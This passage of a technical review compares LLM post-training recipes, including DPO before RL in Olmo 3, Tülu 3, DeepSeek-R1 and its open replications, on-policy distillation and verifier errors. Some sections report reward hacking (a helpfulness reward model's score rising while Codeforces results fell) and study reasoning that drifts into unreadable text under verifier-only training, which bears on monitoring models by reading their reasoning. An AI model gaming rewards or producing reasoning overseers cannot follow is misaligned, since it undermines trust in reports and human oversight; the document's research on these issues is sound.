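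Ettinger and colleagues write that their RL "yields greater improvements when applied after contrastive learning with DPO". On this average, running DPO first led to a higher final score but not to a larger gain from RL. RL added less after DPO than after SFT on six of the ten benchmarks, and it lowered three scores that DPO had raised (AIME 2024, HumanEvalPlus and LiveCodeBench). The case for DPO here is that most of its own gain remains after RL.

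Noise matters for the second of these claims. The team measured how much each score varies when the same model is retested. The standard deviation was 1.48 points for GPQA, 0.88 for IFEval and between 0.2 and 0.6 for most of the other benchmarks. If these errors are independent, the ten-benchmark average has a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. The difference between the two RL gains depends on four such averages, so its standard deviation is about 0.4. The gains of 1.8 and 1.4 points are therefore too close to show that DPO makes RL less effective, and there is no sign that it makes RL more effective. The full recipe's 2.2-point lead over SFT plus RL is much larger than the noise. A third of that lead comes from GPQA, the noisiest benchmark, but the lead is still 1.6 points without it.

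Repeating a test does not capture the variation between training runs, and the team trained each combination only once. The released Olmo 3 Think 7B gives a rough idea of that variation because it also went through RL from the DPO checkpoint. It averages 74.8 on the same ten benchmarks, 2.2 points above that checkpoint. It may have trained for longer, so it isn't a true repeat. But if it replaced the experiment's DPO-then-RL run, RL would appear to add slightly more after DPO than after SFT.

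Throughout training, the run that started from the DPO model kept its initial lead over the run from the SFT model on AlpacaEval 2, where RL did not improve scores. Both runs finished with similar scores on OMEGA, a maths benchmark whose training problems supplied about half of the maths prompts. On AIME 2025, RL added little to the DPO model, and the run from SFT nearly caught up. A longer run might therefore close more of the gap on tasks that a program can check, but probably not on chat.

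The two RL runs also used different prompts, because the team removed problems that each run's starting model could already solve easily. When the team also trained the SFT model on the prompts chosen for the DPO model, its results were similar, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the lead.

This design supports including a preference stage, but it cannot show that the stage should come first, because no model went through RL before DPO.

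### Signs of a better starting point

One way to judge a starting point is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. DPO raised Olmo 3's pass@k on AIME even though it lowered the model's entropy, concentrating probability on fewer possible next tokens. Less variety would normally make rare solutions harder to find, so DPO probably removed mostly unhelpful variety.

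Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that, under certain conditions, RLVR turns occasional successes into reliable ones. If so, a model with a higher pass@32 has more room to improve. In the four-model test, however, RL after DPO brought little improvement, raising the AIME 2025 score by 1.5 points and lowering the AIME 2024 score by 1.4. The longer run on Think 32B gained 7.4 and 4.6 points on the two tests, but the team did not run RL for 2,300 steps from the 32B SFT checkpoint, so DPO's contribution to those gains is unknown.

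*Thomson* (2026), which describes continual training of large models, measures the same kind of potential for tasks with partial credit. Its recipe uses two DPO stages specifically to prepare for RL. The measure, reward@k, is the expected best reward among k answers. If a model writes $n$ answers and $r_{(1)} \leq \dots \leq r_{(n)}$ are their rewards in ascending order, then

$$\text{reward@}k = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, r_{(i)}$$

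The fraction is the chance that answer $i$ is the best in a random set of k answers. For example, four answers with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 have an average reward of 0.5 and a reward@2 of 0.68. When every reward is 0 or 1, the formula gives pass@k. The model scored higher after the DPO stages than before them for every k tested and in every group of held-out tasks. This shows that DPO improved the starting point, but it doesn't show that DPO improved it more than extra SFT would have.

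*Metis-SPECS* (2025) ran a test with that control on a model that handles images as well as text. One version learned from preference pairs through DPO, and the other from the chosen answers alone through SFT. The DPO version had higher pass@8 and pass@32 on MMMU, a benchmark of questions with images. Its token choices were also more varied, with more candidate tokens making up the top 95% of the probability at each step. In Olmo 3, DPO reduced variety, but the comparison was with the checkpoint before DPO, not with extra SFT. Pass@k rose in both studies, which suggests that it is a better guide than entropy to how useful a starting point will be.

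### A lower score before RL and a higher one after

For Olmo 3 Instruct, the best-scoring DPO checkpoint was not the best place to start RL. The preference data favoured long answers. In a fifth of the pairs judged by GPT-4.1, the chosen answer was more than 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. In a fifth of the pairs that came from a large and a small model, it was more than 564 tokens longer. Training on such pairs makes a model wordier, so Ettinger and colleagues limited the difference to 100 tokens for chat and for multi-turn conversations.

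Controlling response length lowered scores after DPO, especially on maths tests such as AIME and MATH, where longer answers tend to do better. The team preferred the shorter model in informal trials and accepted the lower scores. But after RL, the length-controlled model outperformed the wordier one, which had started with higher scores. It also improved more steadily on most benchmarks, while runs from the wordier checkpoint tended to become unstable or get worse sooner.

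They conjecture that the limit on answer length during RL was responsible. The 7B model could write at most 8,000 tokens, and a concise model can fit more useful reasoning into that space. But benchmark scores hardly changed when the team tried a 16,000-token limit for the 7B model. That result fits the conjecture poorly, unless the model they tested was already concise enough for the lower limit not to matter. It also makes the length limit a less likely reason for Instruct 32B's much larger gain on AIME 2025.

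Whatever the cause, a developer who chose the DPO checkpoint with the highest average would have ended up with a worse model. This kind of effect cannot be detected from the released checkpoints, because they include only the version of each stage that the developers kept.

### Tülu 3 from two starting points

Lambert and colleagues had compared starting points on a smaller scale a year earlier. They trained on GSM8K from an experimental DPO checkpoint and from the weaker SFT checkpoint it was built on, with four strengths of KL penalty. Each run allowed about 100,000 rollouts, or 13 passes through the 7,473 problems.

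At the same penalty, the SFT model needed a larger KL to reach the same training reward. The ideal solution predicts this, since a model that starts with more errors has to change more. At the GSM8K accuracies of the released 8B checkpoints, the minimum KL needed to always answer correctly would be roughly 0.27 nats from SFT and 0.17 from DPO.

Each run's KL was measured from its own starting point, so the DPO run's figure leaves out the change that DPO had already made. The experiment shows that RL changed the model less after DPO, but not that DPO and RL together moved it less far from the original SFT model than RL alone.

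Lambert and colleagues found that starting from the stronger model usually led to better test results, even when the models reached equal training rewards. After 13 passes through the same problems, training reward may partly reflect familiarity with them, so the test result is the better reason to start from the DPO model. In the Olmo 3 runs, the SFT model similarly caught up on the tasks closest to the training prompts, but not on all the others.

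Another set of GSM8K runs varied the KL penalty coefficient over a wider range, from 0.1 down to 0.001. Weaker penalties let the model move further from the reference model, and larger KL divergence typically went with lower average scores across all benchmarks. An exception occurred in the experiments that compared different rewards, where the run with the largest KL divergence had the highest average. Allowing more divergence did not necessarily raise the reward on either GSM8K or MATH.

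The Tülu 3 result seems to conflict with Olmo 3, which dropped the KL penalty and still improved on most benchmarks through long runs. But the Tülu 3 runs used a single task, so nothing in the reward discouraged the model from getting worse at others. Olmo 3 was trained on maths, code, instructions and chat together, and such a broad set of prompts may partly substitute for a KL penalty. This explanation remains untested because the two projects also differ in base model, algorithm and learning rate.

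### Preference rewards during RL

Developers can also use preferences within the RL stage itself. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 tried this in different ways and got different results.

Lambert and colleagues got worse results on GSM8K when they added a reward model's scores to the verifier's. The results were also noisier, especially the average across benchmarks. Their general reward model was trained on UltraFeedback, so a better one might have hurt the results less.

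But adding the two rewards also creates a problem, however good the reward model is. When two answers are both correct, the verifier rewards them equally, so any difference in the combined reward comes from the reward model, and training favours the answer it scores higher. As the trained model improves and most of its answers become correct, these differences make up more of the training signal, so it increasingly learns from a rough estimate of quality on a task where correctness was the main concern.

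Olmo 3 uses correctness rewards and LM-judge scores on separate prompts. GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so it never weighs a judge score against correctness. Training on the judged prompts can still affect maths performance, because all the prompts update the same weights.

Training on instructions alone lowered AlpacaEval 2 scores. Mixing in the other prompts prevented this drop, and IFEval still rose about as much. Ettinger and colleagues credit the judge's rewards, which kept answers to chat prompts well formed. These runs started from an SFT model and skipped DPO, so the judge can evidently protect chat quality without a preference stage.

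Judged chat prompts in the RL mixture do not seem able to replace a DPO stage, however. In the comparison of starting points, the full mixture included such prompts, but the run from SFT did not catch up with the run from DPO on AlpacaEval 2. The prompts also give chat performance only limited protection, since Think 32B's score on this benchmark fell during the longer run.

With mixing, the model also earned less reward on each kind of training prompt than when it trained on that kind alone, but its benchmark scores were as good or better. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that mixing may reduce reward hacking, so that less of the reward comes from tricks that help only in training. A simpler explanation is that the model had less practice on each kind of prompt. When Ettinger and colleagues trained on a similar mixture directly from the base model, they described the lower rewards as a sign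 that each skill was under-optimised. Both effects may be present, and the reward curves alone are not enough to tell them apart.

The schedule within RL also mattered. For Instruct, training on maths first and then on a mixture without maths worked less well than mixing everything from the start. Developers who combine their rewards to avoid a fixed order therefore still have to decide how to combine them.

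### Swapping DPO and GRPO

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, ran both orders, though on opinions rather than maths or code. They used survey questions with two to five possible answers, and kept only questions on which two groups of Americans, divided by political party, education or religion, gave different majority answers. They then built training sets in which a chosen share of the answers, from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps, followed the first group's majority and the rest followed the second's.

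The experiment covered three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and five training paths. Every path began with SFT, because the models had to learn to answer with an option number. One path ended there. The other four continued with DPO, GRPO, DPO then GRPO, or GRPO then DPO.

The main measure is an agreement score. If $n_1$ is the number of questions on which the model gives the first group's answer, and $n_2$ the number on which it gives the second's, then

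$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

A score of 0.5 means the model's answers agree with each group equally often. If 70% of the training answers follow the first group and the model's agreement score is 0.9, the model has amplified the imbalance by 0.2.

In the first experiment, every stage before the last used a balanced training set, so most models entered the last stage with little preference for either group. All five paths amplified the imbalance on reworded versions of training questions. The path from SFT through DPO to GRPO amplified it least, and the path from SFT straight to GRPO was next. The paths that ended with DPO amplified it more, whether or not GRPO came before, so the order of stages mattered even when the methods and data were the same.

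Liu, Xu and colleagues offer a possible explanation. DPO made the models very confident in one answer, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of identical answers. If a model choosing between two answers picks one of them 60% of the time, 98% of its groups of eight will contain both, but if it picks one 99% of the time, only 8% will. DPO avoids this problem because its pairs supply both answers, whatever the model would have written.

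The second experiment tested how easily a last stage could undo an existing preference. The researchers used SFT to give eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B different political leanings, from 0.00 to 0.99 agreement with Democrats. Any middle stage used the same mix of opinions as SFT, and only the last stage's mix varied.

Further SFT could always return a model to equal agreement, with a training mix between 40% and 60%. DPO after SFT preserved more of the original preference, and correcting an extreme preference took a clear majority of opposing answers. For some starting models, no mix could restore equal agreement when the training sequence included GRPO. SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO preserved the most of the original preference.

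A weak last stage would explain why the same path amplified a new imbalance least and preserved an old one most, two results that appear to conflict. If GRPO can barely change a model after DPO, the model largely keeps whatever balance or partisan lean it already had. Low amplification would then not be evidence that GRPO treats opinions more fairly.

Part of the second result may reflect the amount of training, because a three-stage path reinforced the original leaning twice before the stage meant to reverse it, while a two-stage path reinforced it once. This could also explain why GRPO followed by DPO was less effective than DPO straight after SFT.

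Preferences that changed between training stages were also less stable. The researchers more often succeeded in flipping a model's answers, through prompts or by changing its weights, if the model had been neutral after its first stage or if later stages had reversed its leaning. A preference acquired late may therefore be easier to change than one that every stage has reinforced.

The mechanism is the most useful part of this study for Ai2's recipe. If DPO makes a model's outputs too uniform, GRPO has less to learn from, and this should hold whether the reward is for an opinion or a correct answer. The size of the effect will depend on the task, because a choice between a few option numbers leaves little room for variety, whereas a long maths solution can go wrong in many places. DPO also lowered entropy in Olmo 3, but the model's pass@k rose and RL still raised its average score.

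The results provide little evidence about which order makes a model more capable, because GRPO here rewarded agreement with an opinion, and survey answers are not right or wrong in the way that sums are. Since DPO can still move a model after GRPO, running it last might repair style and tone, but it could equally damage reasoning that the model had just learned, and neither effect was tested.

### On-policy distillation as a rival to SFT and DPO

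On-policy distillation, which developers use to combine specialist models into one student, is now also a candidate for the stage before RLVR. The student learns from its own answers, as in RL, but the teacher's probabilities guide it at every token, as in SFT.

*Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares OPD with SFT as preparation for RLVR. The students started from the Qwen3 4B base model, and the teacher was the post-trained Qwen3 14B. One set of students learned through SFT on teacher solutions whose answers had been checked as correct. The other set learned through OPD on prompts from the same pool. All the students then went through the same GRPO training on maths problems. The reported accuracy is an average over six maths benchmarks and GPQA.

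The two sets began RLVR at similar accuracy, with the SFT students slightly ahead. After 260 steps, the distilled students scored between 38.5% and 43.1%, and the SFT students between 33.4% and 36.8%. The SFT students had stopped improving by step 100, while the distilled students were still improving at the end.

In this case the preparation did make RLVR more effective, because students with similar starting scores gained different amounts from it. In Olmo 3, DPO raised the starting score but left the gain from RL about the same. There is therefore a stronger kind of evidence that distillation prepares a model for RLVR than that DPO does. This does not show that distillation is better than DPO, since the main experiments do not include a DPO model. The SFT students were also trained directly from a base model, whereas Olmo 3 had already been trained on about 2.3 million examples.

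Entropy before RLVR was again a poor predictor of performance afterwards. The SFT and distilled students had overlapping entropy, and some SFT students with higher entropy still finished lower. Acikgoz and colleagues think distillation's advantage may come from its match with RLVR, since both train on the student's own outputs. DPO on answers from other models, as in Olmo 3 Think, lacks that match. Tülu 3's DPO mixture comes closer because it included some answers from its own SFT model.

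The length of distillation also affected accuracy after RLVR. The best starting point for RLVR was the checkpoint after 50 steps, which was the most accurate before RLVR and reached 43.1% after it. Later checkpoints resembled the teacher more closely but were less accurate. RLVR recovered only part of that loss, and they finished between 38.5% and 40.8%. In Olmo 3 Instruct, by contrast, the most accurate checkpoint was not the best starting point.

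The researchers also reversed the order, running RLVR before distillation, which gives some evidence of how well a capability survives when another kind of training follows RLVR. The student trained with RLVR began distillation at 38.5%, only 3.6 points below its teacher, and ended at 28.4%. Its probabilities moved closer to the teacher's throughout, so distillation met its objective but undid much of what RLVR had taught. A student that began with a short round of SFT instead reached 35.4% and kept most of its gain.

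Applying RLVR to the teacher worked much better. It raised the teacher's accuracy from 42.1% to about 57%, and a student given a brief round of SFT and then distilled from this teacher reached 43.8%. Distilling from the original teacher without the SFT round gave 29.2% after the same number of steps. Developers who train specialist models with RL and then distil them into one student follow a similar order. The result supports putting RLVR before distillation when the two stages train different models, and avoiding that order when they train the same one.

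A final DPO stage could carry a similar risk if its pairs came from a model that reasons differently from the one in training. The comparison is loose, because DPO learns from the contrast between two answers rather than training the model to match a teacher at every token. Testing this would take one more run from Olmo 3's public checkpoints, applying RL to the SFT model, then DPO, and evaluating the result on the same ten benchmarks.

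## Open replications of DeepSeek-R1 without a preference stage

In early 2025, several research groups tried to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, whose weights DeepSeek had published without the training data or code. They trained models on verifiable rewards with no preference stage, and usually with no SFT either. Their models became much better at maths, so preference training is not necessary for that. But the groups hardly tested chat quality and did not report how their models handled harmful requests, the two things DeepSeek's own preference rewards targeted.

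### What DeepSeek did

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. The model generated 16 answers to each question. The KL penalty was very light, with a coefficient of 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps. The penalty could therefore slow the model's movement away from the base model but not limit the total distance.

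R1 itself took four steps:

1. SFT on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with verifier rewards and the reward for staying in one language.
3. SFT on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning answers, most of them sampled from the model after step 2, and the rest covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks.
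4. A second round of reinforcement learning, which mixed verifier rewards with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

According to the settings listed in *DeepSeek-R1*, step 3 starts again from the base model, although a survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), describes it as continuing from step 2. If DeepSeek's account is right, the first round of reinforcement learning affected the final model only through text that the model was trained to imitate.

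DeepSeek published scores for R1-Zero and for R1 after each step. GPQA Diamond is a subset of the GPQA science questions.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1, step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
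| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The first round of reinforcement learning added 15.0 points on AIME and 5.7 on AlpacaEval 2, and the second added 1.7 and 25.5. The preference rewards probably produced most of the 25.5-point gain, but only the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps used them, and the scores don't show how much those steps contributed. Some of the gain may also reflect agreement between the judge used to build the training data and the one used by AlpacaEval. DeepSeek built the 66,000 pairs for its helpfulness model with the judging prompt from Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark that, like AlpacaEval, has a language model compare answers.

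The survey says preference rewards came later because they became feasible only once the earlier steps had given the model a solid foundation in reasoning. This is an interpretation, since DeepSeek did not publish a run that introduced these rewards earlier. DeepSeek did document the reward hacking that led it to use them only briefly. In one run, the helpfulness model's score kept rising while results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell.

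Most of the open replications copied R1-Zero, or the reasoning part of R1, and left out step 4.

### The open efforts

Hugging Face started Open-R1 in January 2025 as a fully open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took some of its training problems from Open-R1's maths collection, OpenR1-Math-220k. The Open-R1 team had seen weaker SFT results on Chinese data, which they attributed to simpler questions. Hu, Zhang and colleagues followed up this observation and found that training on English problems alone was more stable and gave a better model than training on both languages.

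Hu and colleagues, at the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, departed from DeepSeek's method by using PPO without a KL penalty. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, with nothing extra for format. The base model still learned the format quickly, because the verifier only accepted answers in the required place. They trained the 32B model for 1,100 steps on 129,000 problems, then for another 100 steps on about 13,000 that it had solved fewer than four times in 64 attempts.

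Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, tested whether the method works beyond Alibaba's Qwen models, which most replications used. They applied GRPO to ten base models with the same settings and only about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH. All ten improved, and the average over six maths benchmarks rose from 10.6 to 22.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 27.6 to 49.6 for Mistral Small 24B and from 45.9 to 61.9 for Qwen2.5 32B. The trained Mistral model's pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, was 13 to 30 points above the base model's for every k up to 128, so training did more than make the model reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

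The other two projects introduced the changes to GRPO known as DAPO and Dr. GRPO. The *DAPO* team began from the same Qwen model that DeepSeek had used for a smaller version of R1-Zero. When plain GRPO fell 17 points short of DeepSeek's result, they suspected that DeepSeek had left important details out of its paper. Liu and colleagues, who introduced Dr. GRPO, wanted a recipe that needed little compute, and trained a 7B maths model in 27 hours on eight GPUs.

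| Source | Base model | Training problems | Algorithm | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*, smaller run | Qwen2.5 32B | Not released | GRPO | 47.0 |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B | 129,000 | PPO | 48.1 |
| *DAPO* | Qwen2.5 32B | 17,000 | Modified GRPO | 50 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B | About 8,000 | GRPO | 27.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | MATH, harder levels | Modified GRPO | 43.3 |

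The last score is not comparable with the others, which are averages over many attempts. A score of 43.3% is 13 out of 30 problems, which suggests a single attempt at each. Zeng and colleagues trained the same 7B model and got 40.0% from a single run but 24.0% averaged over 32 runs.

Comparing efficiency by training steps can mislead when the steps differ in size. Hu and colleagues report beating DeepSeek's smaller run with a tenth of the training steps, but each of their steps used 8,192 answers, compared with 512 in DeepSeek's, so their model generated about 1.6 times as many answers in total.

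Later models have surpassed all these scores. In Ettinger and colleagues' tests, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored 80.6 on AIME 2024 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 VL 32B scored 86.3. By October 2026, models were solving long-standing problems in mathematics (Sullivan and Koller, 2026, *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*). Even in early 2025, fine-tuning a 32B model on R1's 800,000 SFT examples worked better than these reinforcement learning runs. DeepSeek had done this with Qwen2.5 32B, and the resulting model scored 70.3 in the same tests, at least 20 points more than any of the runs from the same base model.

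### Reasoning gains without the earlier stages

The replications show that a model can learn to reason much better without training on preference pairs. This held for PPO and GRPO, and for base models from four developers. The gains also went beyond competition maths. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32B model scored 74.4 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 55.1 for its base model and 69.2 for Alibaba's own post-trained version.

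Skipping the earlier stages does not necessarily give the best result. Zeng and colleagues' Llama 3.1 8B run can be roughly compared with Tülu 3 8B, which started from the same base model. With reinforcement learning alone, Zeng and colleagues' model scored 79.2 on GSM8K, between Tülu 3's SFT and DPO checkpoints. It scored 23.0 on a 500-problem sample of MATH, below the SFT checkpoint's 31.5 on the full test, and its AIME score stayed at 0.2. The two projects used different prompts and scoring, and Tülu 3 had far more data, so the gap does not measure the value of any one stage. The results do suggest that a weak base model needs more than reinforcement learning on 8,000 problems with a verifier.

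Whether SFT helps prepare a model for reinforcement learning seems to depend on the examples. Zeng and colleagues found that SFT on conventional datasets common before R1 quickly raised a base model's scores but made it perform worse after reinforcement learning, because it explored less. DeepSeek held a similar view of human-written solutions, which often leave out the checking and rethinking that a model needs to practise. After step 2, R1 indeed scored 3.9 points below R1-Zero on AIME, though R1-Zero's training used more than twice as many GPU-hours as all of R1's. In Olmo 3 Think, by contrast, SFT on long reasoning from other models supplied most of the maths ability. None of the replications ran DPO before reinforcement learning, so they cannot show whether a preference stage would have raised their scores further, as it did for Olmo 3.

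### What the base models had already learned

Hu and colleagues released their code, settings, problems and weights, and the *DAPO* team released code and data, so others can inspect their reinforcement learning. However, none of these projects has a fully open recipe, because they all start from base models whose training data is undisclosed. This is true of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and of the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models that Zeng and colleagues used.

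The missing data became a serious problem when other researchers trained Qwen models with random rewards and the models' benchmark scores rose. A random reward does not depend on whether an answer is correct, so it cannot teach a model any maths, and the improvement must come from something the model already had. One explanation is leakage. If the pretraining text included the test questions, almost any further training might help the model reproduce the answers.

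Prompt format, as well as memorised answers, could explain a Qwen model's gains, because the format can hide much of the model's existing ability. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math 7B on five maths benchmarks before any reinforcement learning. It averaged 38.2% with the bare question, 26.5% with Qwen's own chat format and 0.0% with the format DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero. A team that started from DeepSeek's format could therefore see a gain of nearly 40 points without the model learning any new maths. Random rewards might also produce part of that gain if training pushed the model back towards its usual way of answering. A rise in a Qwen model's score is therefore weak evidence that the verifier taught it something, unless the researchers also report a random-reward run or the base model's best score under any format.

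Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5 answers bare questions so well because Alibaba included question-and-answer text in pretraining. If so, these models had in effect been through a form of SFT before the replications began. DeepSeek did not deliberately add such text when pretraining DeepSeek-V3-Base, but it acknowledges that many of the web pages it used contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Those models had been through preference training, so some of its effects may have reached the base model indirectly. The replication recipes have no preference stage, but the models trained with them may still have learned something from preferences.

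### The Olmo 3 RL-Zero control

Ettinger and colleagues built Olmo 3 RL-Zero from their 7B base model, whose training data is public, to remove doubt about whether test problems had leaked into that data. For maths, they selected 13,300 problems from four collections, including those of the *DAPO* team and Hu and colleagues. They removed problems that overlapped with the base model's training text or the tests, and those that the base model solved in all eight attempts. They also wrote a simple prompt for each type of task, because the usual chat formats worked badly on a base model that had rarely been trained on them.

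AIME scores rose sharply in the first few hundred training steps and more slowly after that. The final scores were close to those of *DAPO*, which trained a model more than four times as large for about ten times as many steps. The share of AIME problems solved at least once in 32 attempts also rose.

In the control run, the same base model was trained with random rewards, and its scores on every benchmark stayed flat or fell. This is good evidence that the AIME gains came from rewarding correct answers and not from memory of the tests. Some test questions may still have been in the pretraining data; the result shows only that training with random rewards did not draw out memorised answers. The control run tested only Olmo 3, so the Qwen results remain as uncertain as before.

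Ai2 also deliberately added instructions and worked reasoning to the Olmo 3 base model's data late in pretraining. When the team compared two early versions of the base model, the one with too little reasoning data did not learn to check its work or go back and try again during reinforcement learning, and its answers stayed short. Liu and colleagues saw something similar with the 3B version of Llama 3.2, which reached higher scores in reinforcement learning after extra pretraining on maths. Reinforcement learning from a base model removes SFT as a separate stage, but it still seems to need examples of reasoning earlier in training.

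Ai2 trained separate RL-Zero models for maths, code, instruction following and general chat, and another on all four together. The mixed run improved in every domain, but by less than the run dedicated to that domain. Ettinger and colleagues present this as an open problem in training on several objectives. The trade-off appeared without a preference stage, so dropping DPO does not avoid it. Testing whether the objectives conflict would require repeating the mixed run for long enough that each domain gets as many answers as it had alone.

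### Reasoning that becomes hard to read

A verifier that checks only the final answer does not reward a model for keeping its reasoning readable. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, Mistral 7B's GSM8K score rose from 21.2 to 75.0. The score alone did not reveal that the model was producing incoherent text in a mixture of languages, which the researchers found when they looked into its erratic answer lengths.

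DeepSeek tested its language reward on a 7B Qwen model that it had fine-tuned on R1's data. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages during training. With it, the share of words in the intended language stayed stable, maths scores were about the same and coding scores were slightly lower. A simple program was therefore enough to control language mixing, without preference pairs.

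Mixing languages is only one way for reasoning to become unreadable. Sullivan and Koller define language drift more broadly, as the distance between a model's output and human language:

$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\text{KL}\left(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x)\right)\right]$$

Here $P_{\text{human}}$ is the probability that a person would write a given chain of reasoning and answer in response to prompt $x$. They prove that drift under RLVR has no upper limit, because the reasoning can change in any way without affecting the reward as long as the answer is right. Drift under SFT is limited because a model that strays too far from the example texts does worse on its training objective.

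They also prove that capping drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. This gives only limited reason to doubt that people can monitor a model by reading its reasoning. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that becomes nearly certain of the right one moves away from human language by this definition, even if its reasoning stays clear. Sullivan and Koller note that the theorem does not establish how much drift a useful level of reward requires. Their account of RLVR also allows any sequence of models whose reward never falls, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues found that real training tends to stay close to the starting model.

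The experiments are more informative about practice, though they are small. Sullivan and Koller trained three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, with SFT and with RLVR, five times each. They then cut the models' reasoning off at various points and asked other small models to guess the final answer without seeing the question. If the reasoning is clear, a reader should be able to guess the answer before the end. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning learned through RLVR was harder to follow than that learned through SFT, even between checkpoints of similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference.

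Sullivan and Koller think the reason is that Qwen could already do the task. Its base model often gave a correct answer and then carried on writing new questions, so much of what it learned from RLVR was when to stop. Llama and Gemma had to find new ways of reasoning, and their language changed as they did. If this is right, replications on Qwen will tend to make verifier-only training look tidier than it would be on a less prepared model. Qwen's language can change too, though, since DeepSeek's language-mixing test used a Qwen model in longer and harder training.

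### Correct answers marked wrong

Verifiers also make mistakes. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7B reasoning model answer each problem in a large maths collection four times, then examined the 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based verifier had rejected. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of these (38.5%) were correct. The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found that 199 were correct. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, not of all the model's answers as the abstract says. The collection has more than 250,000 problems, so the verifier wrongly rejected roughly 9% of all answers.

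Most of the errors came from differences in wording, format or notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other. These errors matter most on hard problems, where correct answers are rare. If the verifier rejects the only correct answer in a group, the model learns nothing from that group under GRPO. Early in Xu and colleagues' training runs, the verifier found no correct answer for 50% of the problems, while the language models found none for 35%. The researchers had chosen problems with low measured success rates, probably including many that the verifier had misgraded, so these errors may be less common in other datasets.

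Their remedy was a small language model that rechecks rejected answers. It sped up training and raised scores by up to 10 percentage points on maths benchmarks. This brings a learned judge back into a method that was appealing because it needed none, although the judge only checks whether two answers are equivalent, a much narrower task than choosing the better of two replies.

The replications mostly avoided the problem by choosing questions that are easy to mark. The *DAPO* team rewrote its questions so that every answer was a whole number. If the original answer was an expression such as $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the new question asked for $a+b+c$. Hu and colleagues left out proofs and multiple-choice questions. This approach narrows the training, and Xu and colleagues found that models trained on easily marked questions did poorly on hard-to-mark ones.

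### Chat quality and refusals

The benchmarks in these projects reflect their aims. The *DAPO* team reported results on AIME, and Liu and colleagues on five maths tests. Hu and colleagues added tests of science and general knowledge, and Zeng and colleagues also ran IFEval. None of them had a judge or human readers rate answers to everyday requests, and none reported how often a model refused harmful requests.

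DeepSeek's results suggest that chat quality would have been poor. R1-Zero had nearly the same AIME score as the finished R1, but scored 24.7 on AlpacaEval 2 against R1's 87.6. The Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's examples using only SFT scored 26.2 in Ettinger and colleagues' tests, well below the 69.1 of Olmo 3.1 Think. The missing preference stage cannot explain the whole gap, because R1 had reached 62.1 in DeepSeek's tests after SFT on the same examples and before any preference rewards. Good demonstrations evidently supply part of what people and judges like. The replications that started from a base model were trained on neither demonstrations nor preferences.

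There is even less evidence on harmlessness. DeepSeek's safety tables compare the finished R1 with DeepSeek-V3 and other companies' models, but not with R1 before its last round of training, so they do not show what the harmlessness rewards achieved. The replications could not have supplied this evidence by adding a safety test at the end, because a base model has had little or no training in refusing requests, which leaves little for reinforcement learning to weaken.

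## Other open recipes and where they put preference training

Many open recipes include preference training, unlike most of the R1 replications. Some developers, including Ai2, run it before reinforcement learning, while others run it last or use no reinforcement learning. Few published scores from both before and after the preference stage, but their reports contain evidence about its drawbacks and conflicting arguments about where it belongs.

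### Preferences before reinforcement learning

Moxin 7B comes closest to repeating Tülu 3 on a different base model. *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes training a new base model for about $160,000, then applying Tülu 3's SFT and DPO stages with the same data and settings. In Ai2's evaluation framework, the model scored 81.2 on GSM8K and 36.4 on MATH after DPO. Tülu 3 8B scored 84.3 and 42.0 at the same stage, so most of the result carried over to the new base.

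The researchers also trained a version on Infinity Instruct, another public dataset, and it scored 71.0 on GSM8K and 21.0 on MATH. Switching datasets therefore changed the GSM8K score by about 10 points, slightly more than Tülu 3 8B gained from its whole preference stage.

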